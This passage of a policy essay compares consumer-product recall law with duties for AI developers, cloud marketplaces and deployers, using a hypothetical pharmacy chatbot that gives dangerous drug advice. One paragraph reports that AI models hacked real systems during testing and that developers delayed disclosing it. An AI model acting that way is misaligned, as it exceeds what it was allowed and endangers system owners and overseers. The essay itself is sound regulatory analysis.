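Companies recalled 62% of the toys before anyone had reported an injury or damage. These preventive recalls came about 750 days after the first sale, 150 days later than recalls that followed harm. The researchers suggested that some firms might be delaying to protect their market value.

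However, they counted time from a product's first sale, not from the discovery of the defect, so a company that recalled a product late may have found the defect late. An injury also makes a defect easier to notice. *Before It's Too Late*, by Mao, Dong and Lee, addresses this by treating how hard a manufacturer investigates and when it recalls a product as separate decisions. A firm can delay a recall by investigating slowly or by keeping quiet about what it finds.

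A rival's recall may also help a company find the same fault in its own products sooner, though the evidence for this is thinner. According to strategy+business, manufacturing faults such as lead paint often affect several toy companies at once, and the researchers advised companies to study their competitors' recalls.

A company could also have a reason to let a rival announce a recall first, because its own recall may then attract less attention. That would differ from diffusion of responsibility, because no company expects a rival to recall its products for it. AI developers may have the same incentive. Anthropic and Meta did not disclose that their models had hacked real systems during testing until after OpenAI's July attack became public, although they may not have looked for such incidents before then. A fixed reporting deadline would reduce any advantage of waiting.

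### An AI model on a cloud marketplace

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. The chatbot uses a developer's hosted model, which the chain buys through a cloud marketplace. After an update to the model, the chatbot starts telling customers that some dangerous drug combinations are safe, and a pharmacist notices. The EU regulation would probably not cover the model itself, because it excludes services, but a law for AI could divide the duties in a similar way:

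| Company | Closest role in product law | Possible duty | What it could not do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Manufacturer | Repair or withdraw the faulty version everywhere | Halt it on services that other companies run |
| Cloud marketplace | Distributor | Tell the developer, warn customers and stop new sales; halt the faulty version if the developer does not act | Tell whether the model or the chatbot is at fault |
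| Pharmacy chain | Manufacturer of the chatbot sold under its name | Suspend the chatbot, inform the other two companies and warn customers who received bad advice | Protect other companies' customers |

The comparison holds best for the marketplace. A cloud marketplace can stop offering a model it can't repair, just as a shop can stop selling a hair dryer without understanding its wiring. In June 2026, Amazon told Anthropic and the government about the weakness in Fable 5, much as a distributor must do with a dangerous product. A distributor's duties would also have required Amazon to stop supplying the model if it had reason to think the model unsafe, though Amazon could have concluded that the weakness was too minor for that.

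The comparison with consumer products holds less well for a halt itself. When a shop stops selling hair dryers, people who already own one can keep using it. Switching off a hosted model affects every user at once, so withdrawal and recall become the same act. AWS revoked access to Fable 5 in one evening, and users didn't have to return anything. The developer may also be able to repair the chatbot for everyone by restoring the previous version of the model. Reporting periods of days or weeks may be reasonable for sleepwear, but they would be far too long for a hosted model. An immediate halt also takes the model away from hospitals and businesses that depend on it, however. If the danger is not urgent, the marketplace could refuse new customers while the developer investigates.

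A repository can withdraw published weights by stopping further downloads, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. The CPSC could make Amazon refund buyers who proved they had destroyed their hair dryers, because a destroyed hair dryer cannot be used again. Someone who proves that they deleted one copy of a model may have kept another or passed it on. EU law also requires companies to be able, for six years, to identify the businesses they supplied. A similar rule could help a repository warn the people who downloaded a model from it, but not those who got it from somebody else.

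### Duplicate action and no action

Separate duties make several companies do the same work, but for reports this duplication costs little compared with the loss it can prevent. Suppose three companies each spend $2,000 reporting the same fault. The two unnecessary reports cost $4,000. If relying on one another would create a 1% chance that nobody reported a danger causing $5 million in harm, the expected loss would be $50,000. The CPSC's advice, "when in doubt, report," is sensible for this reason, and because a company can report without admitting that its product is defective.

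Advice to halt when in doubt would cost much more if it applied to every company. Suppose a day without the model costs the pharmacy chain $20,000 and the marketplace's other customers a combined $3 million. If the fault is in the chain's instructions to the chatbot, suspending the chatbot ends the danger, and halting the model across the marketplace as well would waste $3 million a day. If the fault is in the model, suspending the chain's chatbot leaves other companies' customers exposed, and those companies may not know anything is wrong.

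A law could require every company to report a danger and suspend its own affected product, but set the order in which companies must act to stop the model more widely. The importer's duty is a useful template for that order, with a deadline added. The developer would have to repair or withdraw the model within, say, two hours of a credible report. If it did not, the marketplace would have to stop running the faulty version, even if it expected the developer to act soon. The pharmacy chain would already have suspended its chatbot, so its customers would not have to wait for either company.

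The companies would also need a rule for restarting. If each had halted its own part, each might wait for another to declare the model safe, or restart just because another had restarted. The EU regulation lets authorities decide when a corrective measure is complete. An AI regulator with that power could clear the repaired model for every marketplace at once, while the pharmacy chain checked that its chatbot was giving correct advice again.
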